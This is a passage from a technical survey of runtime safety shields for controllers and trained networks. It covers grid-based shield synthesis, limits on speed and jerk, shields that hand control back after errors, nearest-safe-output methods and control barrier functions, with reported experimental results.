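The algorithm takes linear time, but the number of states grows quickly. With 100 distances and 4 speeds, the car has 400 states. A second car with its own distance and speed raises this to 160,000. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

Real distances and speeds are also continuous, so there are infinitely many states. The usual solution is to divide the state space into a grid of cells and play the game on the cells. The opponent then also chooses the plant's exact state within its cell. This keeps the shield safe but makes it stricter. If the grid groups the car's distances in pairs (0–1, 2–3 and so on), the shield allows a speed of 3 only at distances of 8 or more, instead of 6 or more. This shield is maximally permissive for the grid, but it overrides safe actions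 at distances 6 and 7.

If the cells are too large, the grid can be useless. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) computed a shield for a cruise control system that follows another car, a problem for which researchers had previously designed safety strategies by hand. The computation took less than two minutes with a grid of 190,000 cells, but the algorithm classified even the starting state as unsafe. A grid of 1.5 million cells produced a shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the precision of the calculation.

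Much of this time is spent finding out which cells can follow which. For hybrid systems, which combine continuous movement with sudden jumps, this problem is undecidable in general. The 2023 method therefore simulates each action from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records where each simulation ends. In one test, a player must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it when it is high enough. With 3.6 million cells and four points per dimension, the method took 19 minutes, while a tool that calculates guaranteed bounds on the ball's movement took 41 hours.

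The simulations are faster but can miss a possible move, so the shield is no longer guaranteed to be safe against every opponent. On a grid with only two points per dimension, it let an unsafe run through. With four or more points, a million runs with randomly chosen actions produced no violation, which is strong statistical evidence of safety.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, turned the method into an automatic tool within Uppaal, a program for modelling and checking systems that change over time. The tool also compresses the finished shield, which matters if the shield has to fit on a small device. Because neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, Coshy can merge them into larger boxes. It starts from one cell and extends it in one direction at a time. It stops extending in a direction if the box would include a cell with different allowed actions,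 overlap a finished box, or cut an existing region into several pieces. It then stores the boxes as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

| Model | Cells | Time to compute | Boxes after compression | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
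| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

The voltage converter took longest, although its grid is much smaller than the ball's, because its actions have very random outcomes and the tool simulated each one 20 times from every point. Brorholt and colleagues ran each shield 10,000 times without a violation, so they conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99.47% of runs are safe.

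Two controllers for the bouncing ball were trained, one with a shield and one without, and both were rewarded for hitting the ball as rarely as possible. The one without a shield never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. The one trained with the shield hit it about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never came to rest. Choosing randomly among the actions the shield allows also kept the ball bouncing, but with more hits than necessary, so the controller still has to learn to hit the ball less often.

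The grid also needs outer limits, and the user's decision whether to treat leaving the grid as safe affects how much the shield interferes. If Coshy treats leaving as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a fast ball simply because the ball might leave the modelled range, a hit it would otherwise allow.

Better coordinates can greatly reduce the number of grid cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give the example of an object that circles an obstacle without touching it. On a square grid with cells one unit wide, the algorithm marks every cell unsafe. On a grid of angle and radius, it marks only the obstacle's cells unsafe, because the object's radius never changes. For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant in free fall. This cut the grid from 520,000 cells to 650,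 and the computation took 1.3 seconds.

Their results also show that an overly strict shield can lower a controller's score. In a simulated satellite task, the controller earned points for reaching destinations while avoiding obstacles. It scored 1.12 without a shield and 0.79 with the shield from the ordinary grid, which unnecessarily blocked a large area around the central obstacle. With the shield from the transformed grid, it scored 1.50. That shield also used 27,300 cells instead of 176,400 and took 10 seconds to compute instead of 161.

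### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Many safety requirements concern how fast something changes. A vehicle may have to respect a speed limit, stay below an acceleration that would damage its load, and avoid jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) that could injure passengers. In an ordinary safety game, an engineer has to add these quantities to the state by hand. Cano and colleagues derive them from past positions. With a time step of one and positions s₁, s₂, …, they define

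- speed as sₜ − sₜ₋₁,
- acceleration as sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂,
- jerk as sₜ − 3sₜ₋₁ + 3sₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₃.

Speed is the difference between two successive positions, acceleration the difference between two successive speeds, and jerk the difference between two successive accelerations. A limit on speed has order 1, a limit on acceleration order 2 and a limit on jerk order 3. In general, a property of order k depends on k + 1 successive positions.

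The simplest approach is to play the safety game on sequences of k + 1 positions. Cano and colleagues show that the last k positions are enough, because the position an action would lead to completes the sequence. For the car at the wall, the limit on braking is a limit on acceleration, so k = 2, and the last two distances contain the same information as d and v.

They also prove that fewer than k positions are not always enough. In their example, the opponent first reveals a 0 or a 1. The plant then passes through k − 1 identical cells, after which the controller has to repeat the number. A shield that remembers only k − 1 states then has only identical cells in memory, so it cannot determine which number to repeat.

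This memory increases the time needed to compute the shield, which in the worst case is proportional to |S|^(k+1)·|A|, so each additional order multiplies the time by the number of positions. If the plant can reach at most B positions in one step, the time falls to |S|·Bᵏ·|A|. When the specification limits several orders at once, the algorithm can save more time and still produce the same shield by solving them in turn. It first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall, then considers speeds only for those positions, then accelerations only for the combinations that remain.

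Cano and colleagues compared the three methods on a laptop, allowing 60 seconds per shield. The plant was a vehicle on a two-dimensional grid, with random disturbances modelled as an opponent's moves. On a grid of about 40 by 40 positions with limits up to jerk, the simplest method took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Storing only k positions reduced this to 1.9 seconds and 220 megabytes. Solving the orders in turn took 1.4 seconds and used about as much memory as storing k positions.

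On larger grids, the benefit of solving the orders in turn depended on how many candidates the early stages could rule out. In one case they ruled out about 90%, and solving the orders in turn took 19.1 seconds, compared with 48.1 seconds for solving them together. In a still larger case, solving them in turn was the only method to finish, taking 24.3 seconds. Where the early stages ruled out nothing, all three methods ran out of time on a large grid. On one small grid where this happened, solving the orders in turn was slightly slower than solving them together.

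Cano and colleagues also simulated a simple driving policy that tries to hold a target speed while approaching a wall or an obstacle. Each added limit made the shield more restrictive, even though every shield was maximally permissive for its own specification. With limits on higher orders, the vehicle avoided high speeds and sharp turns and took longer to finish.

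## Handing control back after an error

When a shield blocks an action, it often has several safe replacements to choose from, and some of them force the shield to intervene again soon afterwards. From 2015 onwards, researchers therefore also measured interference by how long a shield keeps changing the controller's outputs after an error.

### How one correction leads to another

In a 2017 paper, Bloem and colleagues return to the traffic light example but leave out the emergency vehicle, so the specification forbids only double green and a direct switch of green from one road to the other. Below, "gr" means green for the first road and red for the second. The controller makes one error, "gg" in step 2, and two shields correct it differently:

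| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | gg | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

Shield A gives the second road green in step 2. When the controller gives the first road green in step 3, shield A has to insert a red step, so it changes two outputs. Shield B turns both lights red ("rr") in step 2. Any correct output can follow "rr", so shield B can hand control back at once.

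After a correction, the sequence of outputs the controller produced differs from the sequence the plant received. The controller may continue from its own sequence, but the shield has to ensure that the sequence the plant receives satisfies the specification.

After a shield corrects an output, the controller's internal state can still reflect the output it originally chose, even while its later outputs agree with the shield's. Bloem and colleagues also tested a bus arbiter, a circuit that controls which part of a chip may use a shared connection. Once a burst of four transfers starts, no other access may start until it ends. They planted a bug that made the arbiter miscount and start the next burst one step early. The shield blocked that start, but the arbiter's counter still ran through the burst that had never begun. The connection stayed idle for three more steps, although the shield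 had changed only one output.

A neural network that remembers earlier steps might hold an outdated record, but one without memory that reads the plant's actual state at each step has no record to go out of date. Custard's inputs include its own earlier sending rates, so its record might also be outdated if it receives the rates it chose instead of the ones the shield applied.

### A limit of k steps

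The shields that Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015 are called k-stabilising. An error is an output that takes the controller's history outside the winning region. The shield may change the output at step j only if the controller made an error at some step i with

i ≤ j < i + k

With k = 1, the shield may change only the wrong output itself. Shield B is 1-stabilising, and shield A needs k = 2.

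The difficulty in computing such a shield is that nobody knows which correct output the controller would have produced in place of the wrong one. Its later outputs may fit any of them. The algorithm therefore builds a safety game from three parts:

1. A monitor keeps a set of all the specification states that the controller's own history could be in. After an error, the set contains every state that a correct output would have led to. Each later output removes the states in which it would be wrong. The monitor records a new error only if the output is wrong in every remaining state.
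2. A counter jumps to k at each error and then falls by one per step.
3. A copy of the specification follows the shield's outputs.

The shield loses the game if its own outputs violate the specification, or if it changes an output outside the k steps. The algorithm starts at k = 1 and raises k until the shield can win.

In the example, the monitor tracks three outputs that could have been correct in place of "gg": "rr", "gr" and "rg". The controller's next output, "gr", rules out "rg". Shield B's lights are red at that point, so it can pass "gr" through whether the correct earlier output was "rr" or "gr".

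Bloem and colleagues tested a 1-stabilising shield on a traffic light controller with two planted bugs, at the junction of a highway and a farm road. The first bug made the controller move green straight from the farm road to the highway in a rare situation. The second made it turn only the highway red when an emergency vehicle approached. In a sixteen-step run, the shield changed two outputs, one for each bug.

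The monitor tracks sets of states, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the specification, but not with the size of the controller.

The limit of k steps applies to each error separately, so it does little to limit overrides of a controller that keeps making errors. If a network accelerates towards a wall at every step, each step may be a new error, and even a 1-stabilising shield may override the network continuously. Planted hardware bugs that appear in rare situations are much easier to handle.

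Even short corrections can also make a resource permanently unavailable. In another example from the 2017 paper, an arbiter grants two resources at every request, although it may grant only one. The shield corrects each answer to "resource 2" and hands control back immediately. Resource 1 is never available, even though the arbiter granted it every time. Bloem and colleagues extended the algorithm to prevent this. The designer lists liveness properties, such as "grant resource 1 again and again", and the shield preserves them if the controller satisfies all of them.

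### Errors in quick succession

The 2015 shield assumes that errors are rare. If a second error occurs before the k steps are over, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer limits its changes.

In 2016, Wu, Zeng and Wang, in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, removed this mode. Their example has one input and two output bits. While the input is 0, as it is from step 3 onwards, the output must not be 11. The controller breaks this requirement twice in a row:

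| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 2-stabilising shield | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

From step 5, the controller's outputs are correct again. The 2-stabilising shield still replaces each of them with 01, because the second error put it into the fail-safe mode. The burst-error shield changes only the two wrong outputs.

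The new algorithm solves a safety game with a different monitor. Each time an output would lead to an unsafe state, even after earlier errors, the monitor moves to the set of safe states that a correct output could have reached. It is stricter than the monitor of Bloem and colleagues because it treats an output as an error if it is wrong in any of the possible states. The shield can therefore change a harmless output.

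Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield on 27 specifications, including requirements for car engines, traffic lights and the bus arbiter. The k-stabilising shields could handle bursts for 13 specifications, and the burst-error shields for all 27. The burst-error shields were sometimes much larger. For one specification, the number of states rose from 753 to 27,338 and the computing time from 6 seconds to 24 minutes. For another, the computing time fell from 67 minutes to 8, partly because the new algorithm solves two smaller games before the full one.

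By 2017, Bloem and colleagues had also removed the need for the fail-safe mode. After a second error, their monitor continues from every state reachable from its current set. This lengthens the guaranteed recovery time. They tried six sets of bus arbiter requirements with and without the fail-safe mode. Removing it raised the smallest possible k for five of them, including two where k rose from 2 to 5. A designer can therefore choose between a shorter recovery limit and one that still applies after a second error.

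### When no limit exists

For some specifications, no k is large enough. Suppose that a controller must output either A forever or B forever, and it starts with C. The shield has to replace C with A or B, but the controller may then continue with the one the shield didn't pick. A single error can therefore force the shield to change every later output.

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2016) includes a case study on drone missions where this problem arose. A human operator gives commands such as "monitor this location". A planning program turns them into waypoints, and the shield checks each waypoint before the drone's autopilot receives it. Among other requirements, the drone may fly only between connected waypoints and must leave a restricted zone within two steps.

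Suppose that the drone is at waypoint 3, and the operator wants it to watch waypoint 12, inside the zone:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Shield | 11 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 15 |

In step 3, the planner commands the drone to stay at 12, which would keep it in the zone too long, so the shield sends it to 15. The operator then asks for 13. The planner still issues commands as if the drone were at 12, one move from 13. There is no direct route from 15 to 13, so the shield sends the drone to 14 first. By the time it arrives, the operator wants it back at 12, and the shield has to turn it round. This can continue indefinitely after a single error, so no k-stabilising shield exists.

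The operator, however, isn't trying to keep the drone out of step. If the drone is at 14 and the operator leaves the target at 13 for another step, the shield can send the drone there, and the planner's record is correct again. Humphrey and colleagues designed admissible shields to take such opportunities. If the shield can guarantee recovery within some number of steps, it makes that number as small as possible. Otherwise, it picks a correction that allows the fastest recovery if the controller cooperates.

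More precisely, one strategy dominates another if it never recovers later, whatever the controller does, and sometimes recovers earlier. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. To find one, the algorithm uses a Büchi game, in which the shield must reach certain states again and again. Here they are the states in which recovery is over. The computation has two stages:

1. The algorithm finds all states from which the shield can force recovery against any controller, and fixes the fastest way of doing so.
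2. For the remaining states, it pretends that the shield also chooses the controller's outputs and the outside inputs, and looks for the shortest route to recovery. The finished shield then plays its own part of that route.

For a map with 15 waypoints, computing the shield took 12 seconds when the only requirement was to follow the connections. It took 690 seconds when the drone also had to return to its landing site within ten steps once its battery was low. With the controller's help, the first shield could recover within 5 steps and the second within 7. Those are best cases, and Humphrey and colleagues did not measure how long recovery took in actual missions.

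Bloem and colleagues found the same problem in the bus arbiter, where three of nine sets of requirements allowed no k-stabilising shield. This conflicts with earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who listed a k-stabilising shield with 101 states for one of the three sets. The 2017 paper by Bloem and colleagues does not discuss the difference.

In 2017, Bloem and colleagues used a simpler solution for the drone, a pre-shield that gives the operator a list of safe waypoints to choose from. The operator picks the next waypoint from the drone's actual position, so no second history develops and the shield has nothing to recover from. Computing this shield took 1.6 seconds for the requirements that had taken 690 seconds, though on a faster computer. The same approach should work for a network that ranks its actions and reads the plant's actual state.

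None of these three groups tested a shield on a learned controller. Bloem and colleagues tested theirs on traffic light and bus arbiter designs with planted bugs, and later in a drone simulator with a human operator. The other experiments mostly measured how large the shields were and how long they took to compute. They show that the algorithms work on small specifications, but not how quickly a neural network would regain control.

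### Minimising the expected number of changes

A limit on duration does not distinguish between shields that stay within it. Pandya and Wakankar, in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2020), therefore combine two criteria. The designer sets a hard limit on deviation, which the shield must always respect. Among the outputs that respect it, the shield picks the one with the lowest expected deviation over the current step and the next H steps. If D(t) is 1 when the shield changes the output at step t and 0 otherwise, it minimises

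D(t) + E[D(t+1) + … + D(t+H)]

where E is the expected value. The burst-error shield is the case H = 0, which considers only the current step.

At the junction of two roads, H = 0 gives no reason to prefer shield B. Every correction of "gg" counts as one change. Now let H = 1, and suppose that the controller's next output is equally likely to be "rr", "gr" or "rg". Correcting to "rr" still costs 1, because the shield can pass on any of the three. Correcting to "rg" costs 1⅓, because the shield would have to change "gr". The longer horizon therefore selects shield B. (Counting the lights changed would give the opposite answer, since "rg" differs from "gg" in one light and "rr" in two.)

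Fewer changes do not always mean a faster return of control. Imagine a water tank with two pumps, each of which may start at most once in any six consecutive steps. A slow valve has no such restriction, but it must stay open for three steps to supply as much water as a pump does in one. In step 1, the tank is at its minimum level and the controller wrongly leaves everything off. It does nothing more until step 6, when it starts pump 1:

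| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | off | off | off | off | off | pump 1 |
| Shield using a pump | pump 1 | off | off | off | off | off |
| Shield using the valve | valve | valve | valve | off | off | pump 1 |

The shield that uses a pump changes only two outputs, but the second change comes five steps after the error. The shield that uses the valve changes three outputs but finishes by step 3. Starting pump 2 in step 1 would not solve the problem, because the controller might then choose pump 2 in step 6.

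The two definitions therefore lead to different shields. The pump needs k = 6 and the valve only k = 3, so a k-stabilising shield with the smallest possible k uses the valve. An admissible shield does the same, since it can guarantee recovery. But if the controller is equally likely to start either pump in step 6, the expected number of changes over the six steps is 1.5 with a pump and 3 with the valve, so a shield that minimises expected deviation with H = 5 uses a pump.

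A hard limit can reverse that choice. If the designer forbids any change more than two steps after an error, the shield must use the valve. Without such a limit, the choice depends on how likely the controller is to take each action. If it almost never starts a pump so soon after an error, using the pump requires little more than one change on average, but the shield may still have to make a change long after the original error.

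## Choosing the safe output closest to the network's own

A limit on how many steps a shield may change does not limit the size of each change. Suppose a network chooses a steering angle of 31 degrees when the largest safe angle is 30. A shield that replaces it with 30 changes one step, and so does a shield that replaces it with 0. Several methods therefore look for the safe output closest to the network's own.

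### Counting changed signals

If an output consists of true-or-false signals, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of signals in which two outputs differ. In 2019, Wu and colleagues showed how this measure fails when the signals stand for comparisons between numbers.

The example is the car engine from the first section, where μ is the relative error in the air-fuel ratio. The limit on |μ| is 0.2 in power mode and 0.02 after a switch to normal mode. A conventional shield handles only true-or-false signals, so it replaces the comparisons with B₁, which is true if |μ| < 0.2, and B₂, which is true if |μ| < 0.02.

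Suppose the engine has just switched to normal mode and μ is 0.3, which makes both signals false. The shield has to make B₂ true. It leaves B₁ false, because the requirements don't constrain B₁ in normal mode and changing it too would raise the Hamming distance from 1 to 2. To match the corrected output, the error would have to be both below 0.02 and at least 0.2, which is impossible.

Contradictions can also involve several numbers. The conditions x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 1.53 cannot all hold, although any two of them can.

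Hamming distance also ignores the size of a change. The errors 0.021 and 0.19 produce the same two signals, so their distance is 0, while 0.019 and 0.021 are at distance 1. Writing the numbers in binary doesn't fix this, because 7 (0111) is at distance 4 from 8 (1000) but only 1 from 15 (1111).

A solver could search for a suitable number while the system runs, and the shield could try another combination of signals whenever the search fails. Wu and colleagues reject this because the shield must produce an output within the same time step, and the number of attempts it will need can't be known in advance. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a solver on its own can find a safe action for the present step but cannot guarantee that one will exist later.

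### Removing impossible corrections in advance

Wu and colleagues move the check for contradictions into the computation of the shield. The specification is in signal temporal logic, which extends linear temporal logic with time intervals and comparisons between real numbers. The algorithm has six steps:

1. It collects all the comparisons in the specification. Time limits become comparisons too, so "between 1 and 5 seconds after the switch" turns into t ≥ 1 and t ≤ 5.
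2. It replaces each comparison with a true-or-false signal. The result is a Boolean abstraction of the specification.
3. It solves a safety game on this abstraction. The opponent chooses the inputs and the controller's outputs, including wrong ones, and the shield chooses the corrected outputs.
4. It builds a "relaxation automaton", which marks combinations of inputs and controller outputs that can never occur. Some contradict themselves, and others break a physical law, for example by making time run backwards.
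5. It builds a "feasibility automaton", which marks corrected outputs that no real numbers can satisfy.
6. It solves a second game inside the winning region of the first, using both automata.

In the second game, a state is safe if

(it lies in the winning region ∧ its correction is feasible) ∨ its input is impossible

The feasibility automaton removes some of the shield's moves. The relaxation automaton does the same to the opponent, and without it the shield might have to handle errors that cannot happen, so the algorithm might fail to find a shield even when one exists. For the engine, the feasibility automaton forbids "B₁ false, B₂ true". The shield therefore changes both signals when μ is 0.3, which is the nearest correction that a number can satisfy.

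With n comparisons, the algorithm has 2ⁿ combinations to check, but it can skip most of them. It separates comparisons that have no variables in common. When a solver finds a contradiction, the algorithm extracts the smallest set of comparisons that causes it, which rules out every combination containing that set.

### A smooth replacement instead of the nearest one

The game determines only which comparisons must hold. While the system runs, the shield converts each real-valued output into signals and checks whether they need correcting. If they don't, the shield passes the output through unchanged. Otherwise, it must find a number that fits the corrected signals, and there are usually infinitely many.

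It first fits a regression to the signal's recent values and predicts the next one. If the prediction fits the corrected signals, the shield sends it. If not, a linear programming solver picks the permitted value v that minimises

| v − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N |

where v₁ to v_N are the last N values that the shield sent. The rejected value appears in neither calculation, so the replacement is close to the recent outputs and not necessarily to what the controller just asked for.

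For example, suppose that |μ| must stay below 0.2, the last three values were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, and the controller now outputs 0.5. The shield sends 0.08, which it predicts by extending a straight line through the recent values. The solver would aim for the average of those values, 0.06. The permitted values nearest to 0.5 lie just below 0.2.

Wu and colleagues prefer smooth values because the components that read the signal rely on it being stable. This makes sense if the error is a random spike, since the size of the spike is a poor guide to the correct value. It makes less sense if the network changed its output in response to a new input. Suppose a car may brake at no more than 6 m/s², it has not been braking, and the network detects a pedestrian and outputs 6.5. The nearest permitted value is 6, but continuing the recent outputs would give 0. A specification that only limits braking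 would allow the override to choose 0.

Wu and colleagues computed shields for thirteen specifications from seven applications: engine control, autonomous driving, adaptive cruise control, drones, blood glucose control, a water tank and a general control problem. Each shield took 0.08 to 1.15 seconds to compute and had 6 to 164 states. Correcting an output took less than half a millisecond, and checking one that needed no correction took less than a microsecond. The prediction step is meant to save time, but for four of the thirteen specifications a successful prediction took longer than solving the linear program.

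In a driving simulation, two cars approached a junction, where the shielded car had to stop for at least two seconds. Wu and colleagues injected an error at six seconds that made the shielded car accelerate. The shield kept it stationary until the other car had passed; without the shield, the cars would have collided. In an engine simulation, the shield kept the signal μ within its limits in every mode. Other components read μ, so the shield protected them but did not remove the underlying fault in the engine.

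The timing tests used generated signals, some of which violated the specification. These tests show that the corrections are fast enough for these applications, but not how far the replacements were from the rejected values or how a trained network would perform with its outputs corrected.

### Specifications that contain numbers

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method that can select the safe value nearest to the network's output. LTL is linear temporal logic, and a "theory" is a set of rules for reasoning about a kind of data, such as integers or real numbers. Wu and colleagues' method handles only linear constraints on real numbers, while this one also handles integers and non-linear constraints, as long as an algorithm can decide certain questions about them.

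In the running example of Rodríguez and colleagues, the environment chooses an integer x at each step, and the network answers with an integer y. There are two requirements:

- If x < 10, then y must be greater than 9 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 10, then y must be at most x at the same step.

Always answering 10 satisfies both. The specification contains the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x, and the input determines which combinations of them an output can still produce:

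| Input x | Ranges of y with different combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | y ≤ 9; 10 ≤ y ≤ x; y > x |
| 9 | y ≤ 9; y ≥ 10 |
| 8 or less | y ≤ x; x < y ≤ 9; y ≥ 10 |

Each row is a "valid reaction", the full set of combinations that remain available after some input. In the Boolean game, the environment picks a row and the shield picks a combination from that row. Each combination in a row is satisfied by at least one number, so the shield can never require an impossible output.

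### One safe strategy or all of them

Rodríguez and colleagues build two kinds of shield from this game. A controller-based shield contains a single safe strategy, which prescribes one combination at each step. The shield keeps the network's number if that number produces the prescribed combination and otherwise replaces it with one that does. A winning-region shield stores every safe combination and replaces the network's number only if it produces none of them.

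The table below shows the trace that Rodríguez and colleagues use, followed by the outputs of both shields, assuming that the controller-based shield contains the strategy "always answer 10" and that both shields choose the nearest permitted number.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 15 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Network | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Winning-region shield | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 10 |
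| Controller-based shield | 10 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 10 |

Only the network's last output is wrong. Because x was 5 at step 4, y must be greater than 9 at step 5, and because x is now 10, y must be at most 10. The only safe output is 10, and both shields replace the network's 11 with it.

The controller-based shield also changes the first two outputs, although both are safe. For x = 15, its strategy prescribes the range from 10 to 15, which excludes the network's outputs of 6 and 5. At steps 3 and 4, the strategy prescribes any number from 10 upwards, so the shield leaves the network's 13 and 16 unchanged.

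Rodríguez and colleagues prove that the winning-region shield interferes less in general, because it would leave unchanged every run that the controller-based shield produces. The controller-based shield would change some of the winning-region shield's runs, as steps 1 and 2 show. However, the controller-based shield is faster to compute and can use mature synthesis tools, whereas computing a winning region may never finish, especially when the specification includes liveness properties. When outputs are numbers, the controller-based shield still lets the network choose within the prescribed range. It would be pointless with purely true-or-false outputs, because it would dictate every one.

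Simplifying the abstraction also makes a shield more intrusive. An input of 9 leaves fewer options than an input of 8 or less, so a strategy that works for 9 also works for the smaller inputs. The algorithm can therefore save time by dropping the last row of the input table and treating those inputs like 9. The shield remains safe, but it no longer recognises the range x < y ≤ 9.

Rodríguez and colleagues show with an example that simplifying the abstraction can increase the distance from the network's output. Suppose x is 0, the network outputs 11, and the shield has to output a number of at most 9. With the full abstraction it can output 9, a change of 2. With the simplified one it can use only the range y ≤ x, so the nearest number is 0, a change of 11.

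### Finding the nearest number

To select a number, Rodríguez and colleagues use a solver that accepts hard and soft constraints. It must satisfy the hard ones, and it satisfies the soft ones where possible. The safety requirement is hard. If the network chose y, the soft constraint for the nearest replacement y′ is that every permitted number z satisfies

|y′ − y| ≤ |z − y|

Suppose the permitted outputs are 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the network chose 4. An ordinary solver may return any of these permitted outputs, but with the soft constraint it returns 6, the closest to 4.

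In Rodríguez and colleagues' example, the range from 6 to 9 comes partly from another soft constraint, an engineer's preference for outputs above 5. The hard constraint allows 1 to 9, so the example works only if the shield has already rejected 4. Such preferences can conflict with staying close to the network's output. When two soft constraints conflict, the engineer has to weight them.

If any safe integer exists, there is always a nearest one, but there may be no nearest safe real number. For example, if y must be less than 10 and the network chose 11, then 9.9 is safe, 9.99 is closer, and 9.999 is closer still, so the distance can approach 1 but never reach it. In such cases, the solver can find a safe number whose distance from the network's output is within a chosen tolerance ε of that limit.

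A winning-region shield can find the number nearest to the network's output in each safe combination, then choose the closest of these. A controller-based shield can search only the combination that its strategy prescribes, so the nearest number it finds may be much farther from the network's output.

### Tests with trained networks

Unlike the 2019 experiments, those of Rodríguez and colleagues include trained networks. In a grid world, an agent had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, while random noise disturbed its reading of its position. None of the 500 networks they trained avoided collisions completely. They tested ten of the best over 100 episodes each, and these collided in 1% to 6% of episodes without a shield and in none with one. With the shield, the success rate stayed the same or rose, in one case from 86% to 91%. In some episodes, the agent looped endlessly instead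 of colliding. The shield increased the running time by 182% to 251%.

The grid-world agent chooses among four directions, so this test shows that the shield prevents collisions but gives little evidence of how close the shield's outputs stay to the network's own. A second test used a wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 4, whose network outputs a speed and a rate of turning. Besides safety rules, the robot had requirements for predictable behaviour, such as not turning sharply while accelerating, and one that forbade unnecessary turns when the way to the target was clear.

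Rodríguez and colleagues counted the overridden actions in ten runs. In the five runs in which the robot reached its target, a shield that enforced only the safety requirements changed 15% to 23% of the actions, and one that enforced all the requirements changed 38% to 60%. These shares are high for networks that had succeeded 98% of the time in training. The counts do not separate necessary changes from those caused by a strict requirement or a coarse abstraction, and there are no figures for how much the shield changed each action. Each intervention took 52 to 76 milliseconds on average.

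They also timed their shields on the thirteen specifications of Wu and colleagues. Finding a safe number took 0.157 milliseconds on average, and finding the nearest one took about 0.171, less than 10% longer. For the older method they list an average of 0.557 milliseconds. This overstates the difference, because the individual figures closely match the sum of two times that Wu and colleagues published, one for corrections found by prediction and one for corrections found by the solver. Separately, these average about 0.27 and 0.29 milliseconds, which would make the newer method less than twice as fast. The two groups also appear to have used different computers.

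### Barrier functions

Control theory has its own method for choosing the nearest safe output, which works directly with continuous states and doesn't require solving a game. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) presents the theory and demonstrates it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

The engineer first finds a function h of the plant's state x that is zero or positive in a safe region and negative outside it. A command u is permitted if

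ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the region, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the plant never leaves. If every state in the region has a permitted command, h is called a control barrier function.

A safety filter then replaces the network's command k(x) with the permitted command that minimises

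½ ‖u − k(x)‖²

which is half the squared distance between the two. For many plants, the command enters the equations of motion linearly. The constraint on u is then linear too, and the whole problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With a single constraint and no other limits on the command, a formula gives the answer directly, as *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows for obstacles that move.

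Take a small robot that drives towards a wall and can change its speed instantly. Let h be its distance d from the wall and u its speed, so that ḣ = −u. With α(h) = h, the constraint becomes u ≤ d, and the filter sends

u = min(k, d)

where k is the speed the network asks for. If the network always asks for 3 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 3 metres away. At 2 metres it reduces the speed to 2 m/s, and at 1 metre to 1 m/s. With α(h) = h/2, the limit is d/2 and the filter starts to slow the robot at 6 metres. Both filters choose the nearest permitted speed, but the engineer's choice of α determines which speeds are permitted.

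A car cannot change speed instantly, so the distance d alone does not work as a barrier function. The engineer can instead subtract the braking distance and use h = d − v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is its strongest braking. The region where h ≥ 0 plays the same role as the winning region of a safety game. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that, under reasonable assumptions, if any control law can keep the plant inside a region, the function that describes the region is a control barrier function. Finding such a region and function is difficult.

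*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as an open problem for non-linear plants with limited commands, and lists further weaknesses of barrier filters. If the command does not enter the equations linearly, the filter has to solve a harder problem, and its designers can no longer easily guarantee that it will finish in time. Limits on the command or conflicting constraints can leave the filter with no permitted command at a later step. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly. The resulting chatter in the command worsens the plant's performance and wears out its motors and valves.

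### Delaying, dropping and inserting commands

Some controllers issue occasional commands, such as "accelerate" or "cruise", and each stays in force until the next. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer that can delay or suppress these commands or insert new ones. The specification is a hybrid automaton, a set of modes, each with an equation of motion and conditions for entering and staying in it. Because the enforcer calculates how the plant moves between time steps, it can also act between them.

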